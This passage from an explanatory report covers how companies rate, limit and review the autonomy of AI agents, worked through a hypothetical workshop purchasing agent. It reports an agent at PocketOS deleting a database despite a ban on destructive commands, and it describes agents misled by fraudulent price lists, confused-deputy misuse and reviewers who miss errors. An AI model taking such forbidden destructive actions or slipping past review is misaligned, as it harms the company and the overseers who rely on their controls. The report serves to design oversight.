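
With the original labels, 1 to 4, the three methods give three different answers. The labels record only which level is higher, so the working scale could equally use 1, 2, 3 and 10. That change breaks the tie between the sums and reverses the order of the products, although neither system has changed. The tie at 9 depends on the original numbering, so it isn't evidence that the two systems have equal autonomy.

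*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) sets out which calculations remain valid after this kind of relabelling. If all the inputs share one ordinal scale, which shows only order, an average is not allowed, but the median, minimum and maximum are. These three can still rank the systems differently. The router ranks first by median and by maximum, but the purchasing agent ranks first by minimum because one of the router's ratings is 1.

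Even using the maximum requires the three dimensions to share a scale, so that a 4 for resource control outranks a 3 for goal abstraction, and nobody has established that they do. If the assessor relabels only the levels of goal abstraction, as 1, 2, 5 and 6, the purchasing agent's maximum becomes 5 and the router's stays at 4, which reverses the order again. Dominance is unaffected because it doesn't compare ratings across dimensions. A company may still decide to treat a 4 on any dimension as equally serious, but it should record that decision as a policy.

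*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adopts such a policy. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, as does limiting the user to observing. The framework also averages the scores, supposedly to separate the low tier from the medium one. But under the published rules the average never affects the tier, because it can reach the threshold of 1.5 only if at least one score is 2 or more, and a single 2 already rules out the low tier.

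Taking the maximum makes the result depend heavily on one score. In the framework's worked examples, a typical purchasing and payments agent is in the medium tier, below a system that only gives advice but handles regulated data. That placement relies on a score of 1 for action authority, which the scoring guide reserves for agents that read or advise. The guide gives a 3 to agents with full authority to execute transactions, so an assessor who followed its wording could put the workshop agent in the highest tier.

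Liu and colleagues expect critics to call the rule too restrictive, and mention ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. The rule is a reasonable way to make sure somebody looks at an agent, but it doesn't help much in deciding which agent to look at first. Four of their seven example types are in the highest tier and none is in the lowest. A maximum also leaves out everything below the top score. If the director stopped approving the rescue agent's actions, its profile would go from (4, 1, 4) to (4, 4, 4), but its maximum would still be 4.

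### A materiality score for a bank's agents

Banks already sort their mathematical models by materiality, meaning how much harm a faulty one could do, and test the most material ones hardest. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a materiality score for AI agents:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T.

I is impact, the most harm a wrong output could cause, rated from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, rated from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. T is the total for the agent's tools, up to 20. Each tool adds from 0.5 points (reading internal data) to 5 points (irreversible actions such as wire transfers). The highest possible combined score is 38. An agent that scores at least 28.5 is in Tier 1, which gets the most testing, and one that scores less than 15.2 is in Tier 3.

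The limit of 20 prevents a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One of the 17 invented agents in the paper's simulation indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. Simply adding its tool points to I × A would give it 32, close to the top. The formula gives it 9.2, which puts it in Tier 3.

Even with the limit, the document indexer has the highest tool score of all 17 agents, at 20, while the agent that executes trades has 13. Four irreversible tools reach the limit, so a fifth adds nothing. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that tools alone can't lift an agent out of Tier 3, since they contribute at most 8 points. But an agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 has 12.6 points without tools, so giving it 14 read-only tools would bring it to 15.4 and move it into Tier 2.

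The formula also fails the relabelling test. An agent that standardises market data has an impact of 6, an autonomy of 4 and a tool score of 9, for a total of 18.0. It ranks just below an agent that calculates the bank's exposure to its trading partners, which totals 18.2 from ratings of 8, 3 and 9.5. If the fourth autonomy level were numbered 4.5 instead of 4, the first agent would score 19.8 and overtake the second. If that level were numbered 3.8, an agent that reports on the bank's capital would drop from 29.0 to 27.8, and from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

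Most of the ranking doesn't depend on the formula. The 17 agents make 136 pairs. In 110 of them, one agent is at least as high as the other on impact, autonomy and tool score, and higher on at least one, so any sensible formula would rank them the same way. In one pair, the two agents have identical ratings. The weights and labels decide the order of the other 25 pairs, 14 of which involve the document indexer. A bank could therefore trust most of the list while treating agents with close scores as unranked.

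The workshop agent would get an A of 3, because staff read its log daily. If its tools are worth 7 points, an impact of 6 gives it a score of 13.6 and puts it in Tier 3, while an impact of 7 gives it 15.4 and puts it in Tier 2. The formula describes impact in detail only at 1, 5 and 10, so two careful people could easily disagree about whether 6 or 7 is right. The formula also has no term for the goal, so if the company replaced "restock from this list" with "make the workshops more competitive", the score would stay the same unless somebody remembered to raise the impact.

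### Estimating the expected loss

Multiplying measured quantities does not cause this problem. If a company converts its losses from dollars to cents, every result becomes 100 times larger and their ranking stays the same. Marichal and Mesiar list products among the permitted calculations for quantities like money and weight. The company can therefore replace each rating with a quantity that the rated property affects. Goal abstraction affects how many orders are wrong, unsupervised action affects how many of those errors nobody catches in time, and resource control affects how much each missed error costs.

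The expected loss is then

orders per day × share wrong × share of those missed × loss per missed order.

Suppose the agent places 30 orders a day, 5% are wrong, and staff catch half of the wrong ones before they cost anything. Each wrong order they miss loses the full $2,000. On average, 1.5 orders a day are wrong and staff miss 0.75 of them, for an expected loss of $1,500 a day.

The company is considering three changes. It could give the agent a more precise goal, which would reduce the share of wrong orders to 2%. It could have a person approve each order beforehand, which might catch 90% of the wrong ones. Or it could lower the order limit to $500.

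These figures assume that the agent orders as much as its limits allow. In the earlier example, it placed 300 orders in a month, of which 20 averaged $1,500 and the rest about $107. The last column of the table uses that pace, with the same error rates and the loss of each order's full price. It assumes that all the smaller orders were below $500.

| Arrangement | Wrong orders | Missed | Expected daily loss at the limits | Expected daily loss at the usual pace |
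|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 5% | 50% | $1,500 | $50 |
| More exact goal | 2% | 50% | $600 | $20 |
| Prior approval | 5% | 10% | $300 | $10 |
| $500 limit | 5% | 50% | $375 | $33 |

At the limits, the $500 cap is nearly as good as prior approval and much better than a more exact goal. At the usual pace, it is the weakest of the three changes because most orders are already well below $500. The company can also compare what each change saves with what it costs. If approving an order takes five minutes and an hour of staff time costs $40, prior approval at the limits costs $100 a day and saves $1,200. At the usual pace, it costs $33 a day and saves $40, so it is barely worthwhile.

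Another advantage of an estimate in dollars is that the company can find out whether it was wrong by comparing predicted and actual losses after three months. It can't check a materiality score of 13.6 this way, because the score is not a prediction of losses.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) use a similar formula, adapted from the one banks use for loan defaults. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its reach. They calculate the probability from the number of steps an agent takes before anyone reviews its work. If an agent places 30 orders, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong order is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. Lassiter and Bent likewise define an agent's risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity.

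### Guesses, bad days and rare disasters

Every input to the purchasing estimate is a guess until someone measures it. If the share of wrong orders could be 2% to 10%, and staff might miss a quarter to three-quarters of them, the expected loss at the limits is between $300 and $4,500 a day.

The 90% catch rate for prior approval is an especially optimistic guess. If the company's approvers caught only 13.6% of bad orders, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers stopped dangerous commands, the expected loss would be $2,592 a day, more than with the daily log. The estimate is still useful because it shows which number most needs testing.

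An average also doesn't show whether errors happen separately or together. Suppose the agent never makes isolated mistakes, but on one day in 20 it misreads a supplier's price list and gets all 30 orders wrong. Half the time staff notice at once, and half the time they miss the whole batch. The expected loss is still $1,500 a day, but it now comes as a $60,000 loss about once every 40 days. A company that could absorb $1,500 a day for a while might not be able to replace a month's purchasing budget overnight.

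The formula can get even the average wrong if its inputs rise together. For example, a fraudster who sends the agent a false price list causes more wrong orders and also makes them look normal to anyone reading the log. Banks call this wrong-way risk. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent that could move money. An attack occurred in 3% of the sessions and made harmful actions more likely, harder to undo and wider in their effects. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 a session, but the average loss in the simulation was $1,775.

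The worst 1% of sessions accounted for more than nine-tenths of that loss. The agent lost more than about $17,000 in each of them, with an average of about $166,000, and 98% of them involved an attack. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration, so the amounts don't predict what a real agent would lose. But the simulation shows how badly someone could underestimate the losses by looking only at ordinary days.

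The solvent that a workshop can't store safely raises a similar problem for the purchasing agent. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of a fire that costs $3 million, the fire adds $300 a day to the expected loss. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it adds $3,000 a day, twice the expected loss from all the ordinary errors. The company can't tell from its own records which estimate is right. Even 250 working days without a fire are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a daily chance as high as 1.2%.

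The company should therefore use the expected loss for frequent, recoverable mistakes such as surplus gloves, and look separately at the exposure and at any harm it could never repair. Nagaraj and Lee argue that money held in reserve can't make up for an irreversible harm such as leaked data, so the only real protection is to prevent the action. Their proof assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the action before it happens, which is true when someone reads a log the next morning but not when an approver reads each request properly.

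### Rules that depend on the order

A company can also combine several considerations without a calculation, by writing a table of the review each kind of action needs. Goujon (2026) proposes this for banks in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*. The amount, the level of risk and whether the action is reversible together determine how much human control it gets. The agent carries out small, reversible actions by itself. People check intermediate ones afterwards and approve larger ones beforehand, and the agent is not allowed to take some actions at all.

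For the purchasing agent, such a table might look like this.

| Order | The supplier accepts cancellations for 48 hours | The supplier doesn't accept cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goods up to $500 | The agent orders, and staff read the log | The storekeeper approves first |
| Ordinary goods from $500 to $2,000 | The agent orders, and the storekeeper gets a notice the same day | The purchasing manager approves first |
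| Hazardous goods, or any order from a new supplier | The purchasing manager approves first | The agent may not order |

To fill in the table, someone at the company only has to choose a sensible response for each of the six cases, without deciding how many dollars a cancellation right is worth. They can check the answers using dominance, since an order that is worse than another in every respect should never get less review. This table passes because the review gets stricter from left to right and from top to bottom.

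Published rule tables differ mainly in how they treat irreversible actions and unfamiliar ones. Goujon sends every irreversible action to a person, however minor. That suits an order for steel cut to size, but sending an email is also irreversible, so an agent following the rule literally would have to ask before requesting each quote by email.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also requires approval for irreversible, risky or expensive actions. For medium-risk actions, the user gets a notice and perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. This protects someone at the screen, but it counts for nothing on the working scale if the storekeeper is at lunch. The guide also suggests that software could learn the thresholds by no longer asking about actions the user always approves. This is risky when people approve nearly everything, as Claude Code's users did, because the software might soon stop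 asking.

The approval rules in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) handle unexpected actions better. The system first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of safe ones, and sends everything else to a person. If signing a lease were on neither list, the purchasing agent would have to ask before doing it. The paper sorts actions by reversibility and impact, and warns that coarse categories block safe actions while fine ones take a lot of work to maintain. With four price bands, three levels of risk and two kinds of cancellation terms, the workshop company would have 24 cases to decide and keep up to date.

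Goujon leaves the choice of thresholds to future work. *When Not to Automate* (2026) argues for caution where one kind of mistake is permanent. A firm can automate a skilled buyer's job next year, but it can't recover the buyer's knowledge on demand once that knowledge is lost. The same reasoning supports requiring approval for cut steel, because the company can drop the requirement later but can't reverse the cutting. The paper also insists that each institution own and document its thresholds, which at least gives people specific thresholds to dispute.

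Rules based on amounts need a running total, because the agent can split a large order into smaller ones. These rules are also based only on the action, whatever instruction led to it. A $400 order for spare parts gets the same treatment whether the agent was following a list or had decided by itself that faster repairs would make the workshops competitive. The company could add a row for purchases that no list or plan covers.

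### Whether one score is worth having

The best argument for a single score is that people have limited time. A company that has 300 agents and can examine 30 of them this quarter has to rank them, and dominance will leave many pairs unranked. A single score ranks them immediately. It also allows simple rules, such as sending every agent above a certain number to an outside tester, and makes it harder for a department to negotiate an exception for its favourite project. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, has drafted a scoring system for agents' security risks.

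Narayanan and Nagaraj use their score fairly safely, because the tier determines how much testing an agent gets rather than whether it may run. Depending on the tier, the bank must collect at least 500, 200 or 50 samples of the agent's reasoning as a baseline. A Tier 1 agent keeps working unless it fails a test, its reasoning drifts too far from that baseline, or an agent it depends on has failed. If the score puts two similar agents in the wrong order, one gets more testing than it needs and the other gets less, which is a tolerable mistake.

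Using a score to grant permission is more dangerous, because a strength in one area can offset a weakness in another. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that research on delegation needs evidence that an agent can take on more without people losing control, rather than a single autonomy score. Under their standard, which they call justified delegation, a system should get only tasks for which it can show that it is competent, stays within limited authority, provides evidence of what it did, and can return to a safe state when something goes wrong.

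The system has to meet all of these conditions. If the purchasing agent chose suppliers very well but nobody could cancel its orders, it might still pass on a weighted average, but it would fail Zhu and Cai's standard. They also give examples of laboratory systems that no single level would describe well, such as one that plans new experiments but needs a person to move the samples, and one that runs an instrument day and night but follows a fixed procedure.

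Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion using the mathematics of risk, although Nagaraj is one of the two people who proposed the materiality score. An agent might lose money, leak customers' records and break a regulation in the same session, and there is no agreed rate for converting one of these harms into another. Choosing a rate, they write, "hides a value judgement inside a constant". They would replace the single number with a list of every combination of controls that makes the agent acceptable.

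In a simulation, Nagaraj and Lee varied how much of an agent's work people reviewed and how much of it could be reversed, and found that 53% of the combinations were acceptable. Below a certain amount of review, no amount of reversibility was enough, because some of the agent's payments could not be recovered. A single score that added the two controls would not have shown this. Which combinations count as acceptable also depends on value judgements. When Nagaraj and Lee judged the agent by its average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, none of the combinations they tried was acceptable.

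The workshop company could use a combined score to decide which agents to examine first, provided that it treats close scores as ties and keeps each agent's profile beside its score. It should base permission on the profile, the possible losses and the evidence that its controls work.

Zhu and Cai describe their standard as a heuristic and don't specify how much competence is adequate, so two managers could apply it honestly and disagree. They also define justified delegation as the largest class of tasks that meets the conditions, but there may not be a largest one. The workshop company's evidence might support a broad instruction with a $500 prepaid card (3, 3, 2), or a fixed list with the whole budget (2, 3, 3), but not a broad instruction with the whole budget. Neither acceptable profile exceeds the other, so the company would have to decide which kind of freedom is more useful.

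## Setting the limits of a delegation and revising them

The workshop company has to choose limits for its purchasing agent, including how much it may spend, who reviews its orders and how precisely to word its instruction. Economists have studied a simpler version of this choice since the 1970s. In that version, a principal hands a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal can't use payments to change what the agent wants, and can only choose which decisions to allow.

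### Why a cap can make delegation worthwhile

Bengt Holmström introduced the problem in 1977 and developed it in *On the Theory of Delegation*. Suppose a workshop needs between 0 and 100 boxes of gloves each month, every amount is equally likely, and only the agent knows the right amount. The agent always wants to order 30 boxes too many. The company's loss is the square of the error, so an order off by 20 boxes causes four times the loss of one off by 10.

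Economists usually put the decision on a scale from 0 to 1 and call the agent's bias b, which here is 0.3. If the company decides for itself, its best guess is 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The agent knows the right answer, but if it decides freely, it is always off by b, so the loss is b², or 0.090, which is slightly worse than the company's guess.

The company does better if it lets the agent order any amount up to a cap of 1 − b, which is 0.7. In the 40% of months when the workshop needs less than 0.4, the agent still orders 0.3 too much and the loss is 0.09. In the other 60% it orders exactly 0.7. Its error then ranges evenly from 0.3 too much to 0.3 too little, for an average loss of 0.03. The overall loss is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.054. For any bias up to 0.5, the formula is

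loss with a cap = (1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

| Agent's bias (b) | The company guesses | The agent decides freely | The agent decides up to a cap of 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.5 the agent always orders the capped amount, 0.5, so the company might as well guess.

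In general, the best cap is the decision the principal would choose knowing only that the agent has reached the cap (Ball and Gao 2023, *Benefiting from Bias*). A cap of 0.7 meets this condition here, because the agent reaches it when the workshop needs more than 0.4, and the average need in those months is 0.7. The company doesn't have to get the cap exactly right, since with a bias of 0.3 any cap from 0.45 to 1 is better than both guessing and free delegation.

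According to Ball and Gao, Holmström proved that a range of permitted decisions is best in this case. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, later found that the best rule can jump from one decision to another if the two sides disagree enough. In the most extreme cases, the principal should offer only two choices, such as 20 boxes or 80. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, showed that a range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

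### What changes when the agent is software

The purchasing agent differs from the theory's agent in several ways, most of which make delegation riskier. The theory's agent knows the right answer, but a language model may treat a wrong answer as right. Even an unbiased agent would give the company an average loss of 0.083, the same as guessing, if its random errors had a standard deviation of 0.29.

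The calculation also requires the company to know the agent's bias, but it may not know whether the agent buys too much or too little, and the bias could change when the vendor updates the model. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that one cap for every agent is still best if the principal dislikes large errors strongly enough. But if the purchasing agent might buy too little, the company also needs a minimum stock level.

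The theory assumes that the agent can't make a forbidden decision, but PocketOS's agent deleted the database even though PocketOS had forbidden destructive commands. The theory also covers a single decision about a single number, whereas the purchasing agent makes hundreds of decisions and can split a large order to get under a cap. Finally, the theory measures losses by squared error, which is a poor measure of the damage from a fire.

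Some of the differences favour the company. Ball and Gao study an agent that must make an effort to learn the right answer and might not do so. The best rule may then forbid the middling decisions that an uninformed agent would choose, say anything between 45 and 65 boxes, to discourage guessing. At some levels of required effort, the principal even does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one. The workshop company can more simply make its ordering software reject any order that doesn't follow a stock count. It can also measure the agent's bias by running it on last year's stock records, which it could hardly do with a human buyer.

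The company therefore can't get its order limit from the formula for the cap. It can still use the more general result that an enforced limit can make it worthwhile to delegate to an agent it couldn't trust with a free choice, and that a more biased agent needs a tighter limit.

### Six decisions in order

The company should first decide what loss it can't accept. It can then set resource limits, choose the type of review, write the goal, run a trial, and record who is responsible and when the arrangement ends. The resource limits come before the review and the goal because they still work when the agent has misread its instruction and nobody is checking what it does.

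Suppose the company decides that it can't accept losing more than $10,000 before someone stops the agent. It also lists harms that money can't put right, such as an injury or a leak of customers' details. It should do both before anyone estimates how much the agent will save, because expecting a large saving can make people more willing to accept a large loss.

To keep the loss well below $10,000, the company starts with four of its 20 workshops. These four normally spend about $2,800 a week. The company gives the agent no credit accounts, only a prepaid card with $3,000 on it. The purchasing manager tops up the card every Monday after reading the week's log, so if nobody reads the log, the agent runs out of money. The company limits the harms on the list in other ways. The agent's supplier accounts offer no hazardous goods, and the agent has no access to customers' details or to the shared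 folder where someone might have saved a password.

Staff review the agent's log each working morning. The agent may order goods without approval only if they cost up to $500 and the supplier accepts cancellations for 48 hours. The storekeeper approves all other orders before they are placed. The ordering software holds any order the agent makes after Friday's review until Monday's, because the right to cancel it would otherwise run out over the weekend.

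The company then writes the goal using the more exact version of the instruction, which specifies two weeks' stock of listed items and sets rules for comparing products and sharing out shortages. This puts goal abstraction at level 2, and the agent's first autonomy profile is (2, 3, 2), or (2, 1, 2) for orders that the storekeeper approves.

A trial can begin without any spending. The company first runs the agent on past stock records and has a buyer check its orders, then lets it propose orders for a few weeks while the buyer continues to place them. The agent uses the card only after both stages. The four workshops place about 110 orders in eight weeks. If none of them contains a serious error, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 2.7%, at the 95% confidence level. The company would need 299 orders without a serious error to show that the rate is below 1%. It could run that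 many from old records in an afternoon, but this wouldn't test how the agent responds to a supplier's misleading email.

Finally, the company records what it has decided. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a table for the AI agents that security teams use, such as one that deletes phishing emails from staff mailboxes. Each row covers one workflow and records how independently the agent may take each kind of action, who answers for it, where a person can step in, what harm remains possible, and what would reopen the decision, including an expiry date. Zeltser says the same columns would suit an agent that pays invoices, so they should also suit one that buys gloves.

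| Entry | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | (2, 3, 2) for listed goods up to $500 that suppliers will take back, and (2, 1, 2) for other orders |
| Accountable person | The purchasing manager |
| Gate | The storekeeper approves the other orders, and the manager tops up the card |
| Remaining risk | The loss of $3,000, or a workshop that runs short over a weekend |
| What reopens the decision | A new model, tool or supplier, a change in cancellation terms, or a new person reading the log |
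| Expiry | Three months after the agent starts to use the card |

Zeltser's table has no column for the goal, so the company should attach the exact instruction. The table also doesn't enforce anything by itself. Zeltser says each row must be backed by permission settings, or by a manual check where the software has no suitable setting. The expiry date must be enforced too. If nobody renews the arrangement, the card should stop working and the agent should go back to proposing orders. If expiry only triggered a reminder, the agent could keep buying for as long as the manager ignored it.

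### When one limit can pay for another

After a good trial, the company might want to let the agent decide how much stock to hold. That would raise goal abstraction to level 3, and the share of wrong orders might rise from 2% to 5%. The quantities in the expected-loss formula are multiplied together, so the company could keep the average loss the same by dividing another quantity by 2.5. It could lower the order limit from $500 to $200, if most losses are close to the limit, or staff could reduce the share of wrong orders they miss from 50% to 20%.

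The order limit may have to fall further than this because a vaguer goal makes the log harder to check. If staff also miss 60% of wrong orders instead of 50%, the limit has to fall to about $167.

Trade-offs of this kind work for frequent mistakes that the company can afford. In the worst case, a low spending ceiling can make up for less review, but more review often can't make up for a high ceiling. With $3,000 on the card, the agent couldn't spend more than that even if staff read the log only once a week, although they would lose the chance to cancel most orders. With $30,000 on the card and no limit on how fast the agent can order, even hourly checks might come too late.

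Some harms depend on only one of the limits, so tightening the others doesn't help. PocketOS's agent had a narrow, routine task, but it found a token that let it delete everything. A low spending limit doesn't make it safe for an agent to email customers' details to a supplier. The company also can't make up for endangering its neighbours by reducing its own losses, since the neighbours would still bear the harm.

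A review may also be too weak to pay for anything. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives the smallest share of an agent's work that reviewers must check to reach a target:

share to review = (target − agent's success rate) ÷ ((1 − agent's success rate) × share of errors that reviewers catch).

Suppose the agent gets 95% of orders right under the broader instruction, and the company wants 98% of orders to be right after review. If staff catch 90% of the wrong orders they look at, they have to review two-thirds of all orders. If they catch 60%, they have to review every order. If they catch half, the formula gives 120%, so they would miss the target even if they reviewed every order. The company would then have to improve the agent, narrow its goal, find better reviewers or accept a lower target.

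### Measuring the agent before anyone corrects its work

Azevedo's model separates how often the agent is right before review from how often the work is right afterwards. A company that confuses the two may credit the agent with the review's corrections and end the review. If the purchasing agent gets 95% of orders right and staff correct 60% of the rest, the workshops receive the right goods 98% of the time. A manager who sees only the 98% might decide that the agent no longer needs checking, but without review, wrong orders would rise from 2% to 5%.

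Azevedo calls this masking and measures it by dividing the success rate after correction by the rate before it. In the main worked example, the rates are 90% and 66.7%, for a ratio of 1.35. Part of that ratio arises because the model's estimate of the success rate drifts towards zero as records become out of date. The agent's true success rate in the example is 80%, and the ratio calculated from that rate would be only 1.18. The company should still record what the agent ordered before anyone changed it, which takes very little effort.

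The model also estimates how long a system can run before a person has to intervene:

time = (best achievable quality − required quality − allowance for complexity) ÷ rate of decline.

The allowance for complexity grows with the number of unpredictable choices in the workflow, such as which tool an agent will use next. Suppose 98% of the workshops' orders are correct after review, the company needs 96%, and quality falls by a quarter of a percentage point each month. Ignoring complexity, quality will fall to the target in about eight months. That figure is an average, so quality will often fall below the target sooner, and an expiry date after three months leaves a sensible margin.

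Azevedo tested the model on simulations and on a reconstructed software-delivery workflow with 2,400 items. In the simulations, the predicted quality of chains of agents was always within 0.002 of the result. Doubling the rate of decline roughly halved the time before intervention, as the formula implies, but the predicted times were about 20% too long. A policy that based authority on corrected results granted 36% too much. For the reconstructed workflow, the formula predicted about 5.3 time units before intervention was needed.

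These results are weak evidence about real companies because the simulator uses the same assumptions as the theory. Both assume that every outcome is either right or wrong, that reviewers always catch the same share of errors, and that agents don't learn to get around reviewers. The assumption about reviewers wouldn't hold for Anthropic's paid testers, who caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Azevedo acknowledges these limits and notes that the main experiments also lack a comparison with strong alternative methods.

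The rule at the centre of the model is harder to accept. It allocates work to the delegate in proportion to p × √(p(1 − p)), where p is the agent's success rate before correction. This is highest when p is 75%. A kind of task that the agent gets right 99% of the time would receive less than a third as much work as one at 75%. Azevedo explains this by saying that reviewers rarely find errors in very reliable work. That is a good reason to review the glove orders less, but it doesn't seem like a reason to delegate fewer of them. The company would do better to keep Azevedo's two measurements and decide for itself how much of each kind of work to delegate.

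### Passing authority along a chain of agents

The purchasing agent may pass some of its work to another agent, such as one that collects quotes. This is called sub-delegation, and authority should shrink or stay the same at each step. If the purchasing agent isn't allowed to buy solvent, its helper shouldn't be either. If its authority ends on Friday, the helper's should end by then too. And if it has an exact instruction, it shouldn't give the helper a vaguer one.

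Helpers also need a shared limit, because several small budgets can add up to a large one. They have to share the $3,000 card, or the agent has to divide the money among them. The company can avoid the problem here by giving the quote collector no money, since it only has to ask for prices.

A helper may also have wider powers from another source. Suppose the forecasting agent also works for the finance department and can make payments. The purchasing agent, or a fraudster who has misled it, could ask the forecasting agent to pay a supplier. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem: someone gets a program to use authority that they lack themselves. To prevent this, the forecasting agent should have only the purchasing agent's permissions while it works on the purchasing agent's requests.

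*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets out a framework for delegation chains. An agent can have standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, it gets access only when needed and for as long as the task takes, with a person's approval where appropriate. Permissions can also cover only part of a tool, such as the right to read certain rows of a database. If monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour, it cancels the credentials of every agent further down the chain.

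Cancelling credentials works only if the cancellation reaches every system that accepts them. If a supplier's website checks a login once and then accepts it for 30 days without checking again, a helper could go on ordering for up to a month after the company revokes its access. A 15-minute login would limit this to 15 minutes. The company should therefore use credentials that are both short-lived and revocable. It should also practise revoking them by cancelling a test agent's access and timing how long its helpers keep working.

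The company also has to know whom each agent is acting for. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes credentials that tie an agent's actions to a responsible person for a limited time. It treats overspending a budget or acting after the time limit as security threats. The scheme also compares an agent's behaviour with its registered model to detect whether someone has swapped the model. It is designed for open networks whose participants share no trusted authority. A company whose agents all use its own login system can probably manage with ordinary expiring credentials, although it should still tie each permission to a particular version of the agent.

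Responsibility can get lost in a long chain of delegation even when the permissions are sound. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore makes each agent answerable for the work it passes on. If A delegates to B and B to C, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. At certain points, called liability firebreaks, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

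The framework also requires "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating a task only if someone can verify the result. If a task is too subjective or complicated to check, the agent divides it until someone can check each piece. "Make the workshops more competitive" might become a hundred small tasks, such as finding a cheaper supplier of drill bits.

Dividing a goal into tasks doesn't guarantee that completing them will achieve what the principal wanted. All hundred tasks could pass their checks and still leave the workshops no more competitive. The framework describes a related danger, that someone could split a harmful project into tasks that each look innocent. A signed report from B is only as reliable as B's checking, and B may avoid admitting that it chose a bad helper. The framework suggests having a third party certify B's methods, but the same doubts then apply to the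 third party.

The liability rule is also hard to apply, because an AI agent can't pay damages. "Full liability" has no practical effect unless a company or an insurer is bound to pay on the agent's behalf. The framework is a proposal with no reported trial. As Azevedo points out, it also gives no formal bounds, so the workshop company can't use it to work out when a chain is too long. The rules about permissions are much easier to adopt than the rest, because each removes access that a helper doesn't need.

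### Certificates from an outside body

A company that buys an agent may not be able to examine how it works. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates. Each certificate would state the highest level, on their five-level scale of autonomy, at which an agent can operate given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. The issuer could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a business.

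To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent acts at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or putting the agent in a new setting, though a minor change might need only a quick review. Other agents could read the certificate before working with the certified agent.

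Feng and colleagues also suggest how to test an agent's level of autonomy. In an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it doesn't reach the required score, a user then approves or rejects its actions. The user becomes more involved each round until the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds alone is at level 5, and one that needs its user to direct the work is at level 1.

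Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, but an assisted evaluation seems to measure capability instead. It would put any agent that can do the tasks alone at level 5. It finds the least help the agent needs, which is useful to know before a trial, but reveals little about whether the agent waits for permission when it is supposed to. A better test would give the agent chances to act without permission and count how often it took them.

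A certificate would also leave out much of what the workshop company needs to know, such as how much money the agent has to spend and whether the storekeeper reads requests before approving them. It would go out of date if an employee gave the agent a new password. Feng and colleagues themselves observe that an agent that can earn money alone poses similar risks to one that needs a simple approval to do so. Issuers may also be reluctant to fail developers who pay them.

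Certificates could still save every customer from repeating the same tests. The workshop company could use a certificate as evidence about the product and then set its own limits on money, access and goals.

### Widening and narrowing the agent's authority

After three months the purchasing manager has to renew the arrangement, change it or let it lapse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes graduated authority, under which a new agent has spending caps and mandatory oversight, and an agent with a good reputation has much looser caps and much less oversight. But an agent can build a good record on easy tasks, and a thousand correct glove orders are poor evidence that it can order compressor parts correctly. The manager should also judge the agent on its orders before staff corrected them, since otherwise the agent would get credit for the storekeeper's corrections.

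The company should widen one dimension at a time, so that it can tell what caused any change in the results.

| Proposed change | Evidence the company would want | New profile |
|---|---|---|
| Buy for all 20 workshops | 299 orders without a serious error before correction, including past cases, and staff who still catch most planted errors when the log is five times as long | (2, 3, 2) |
| Decide how much stock to hold | Choices that match the managers' in most of 50 past cases, and a lower order limit to pay for the extra errors | (3, 3, 2) |
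| Order cut steel without approval | None would be enough, because nobody could cancel a wrong order after reading the log | No change |

The first change leaves the profile the same, although the agent does five times as much work. The workshops together spend about $14,000 a week, so a weekly top-up would put more than $10,000 at risk. The manager can instead top up the card to $7,000 twice a week, reading the log each time. The company fixed the unacceptable loss at the start, so it doesn't have to argue about it again when the agent is doing well.

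Narrowing the agent's authority should be quicker and need less proof than widening it, because a mistaken narrowing makes some orders late, while wrongly leaving the authority in place could lose the company whatever is on the card. Software can apply some of the triggers automatically. It can stop all orders if nobody has opened the log by noon on a working day, or if the agent tries to use an account without permission. When the vendor releases a new model, the agent can go back to proposing orders until it has passed the old cases again.

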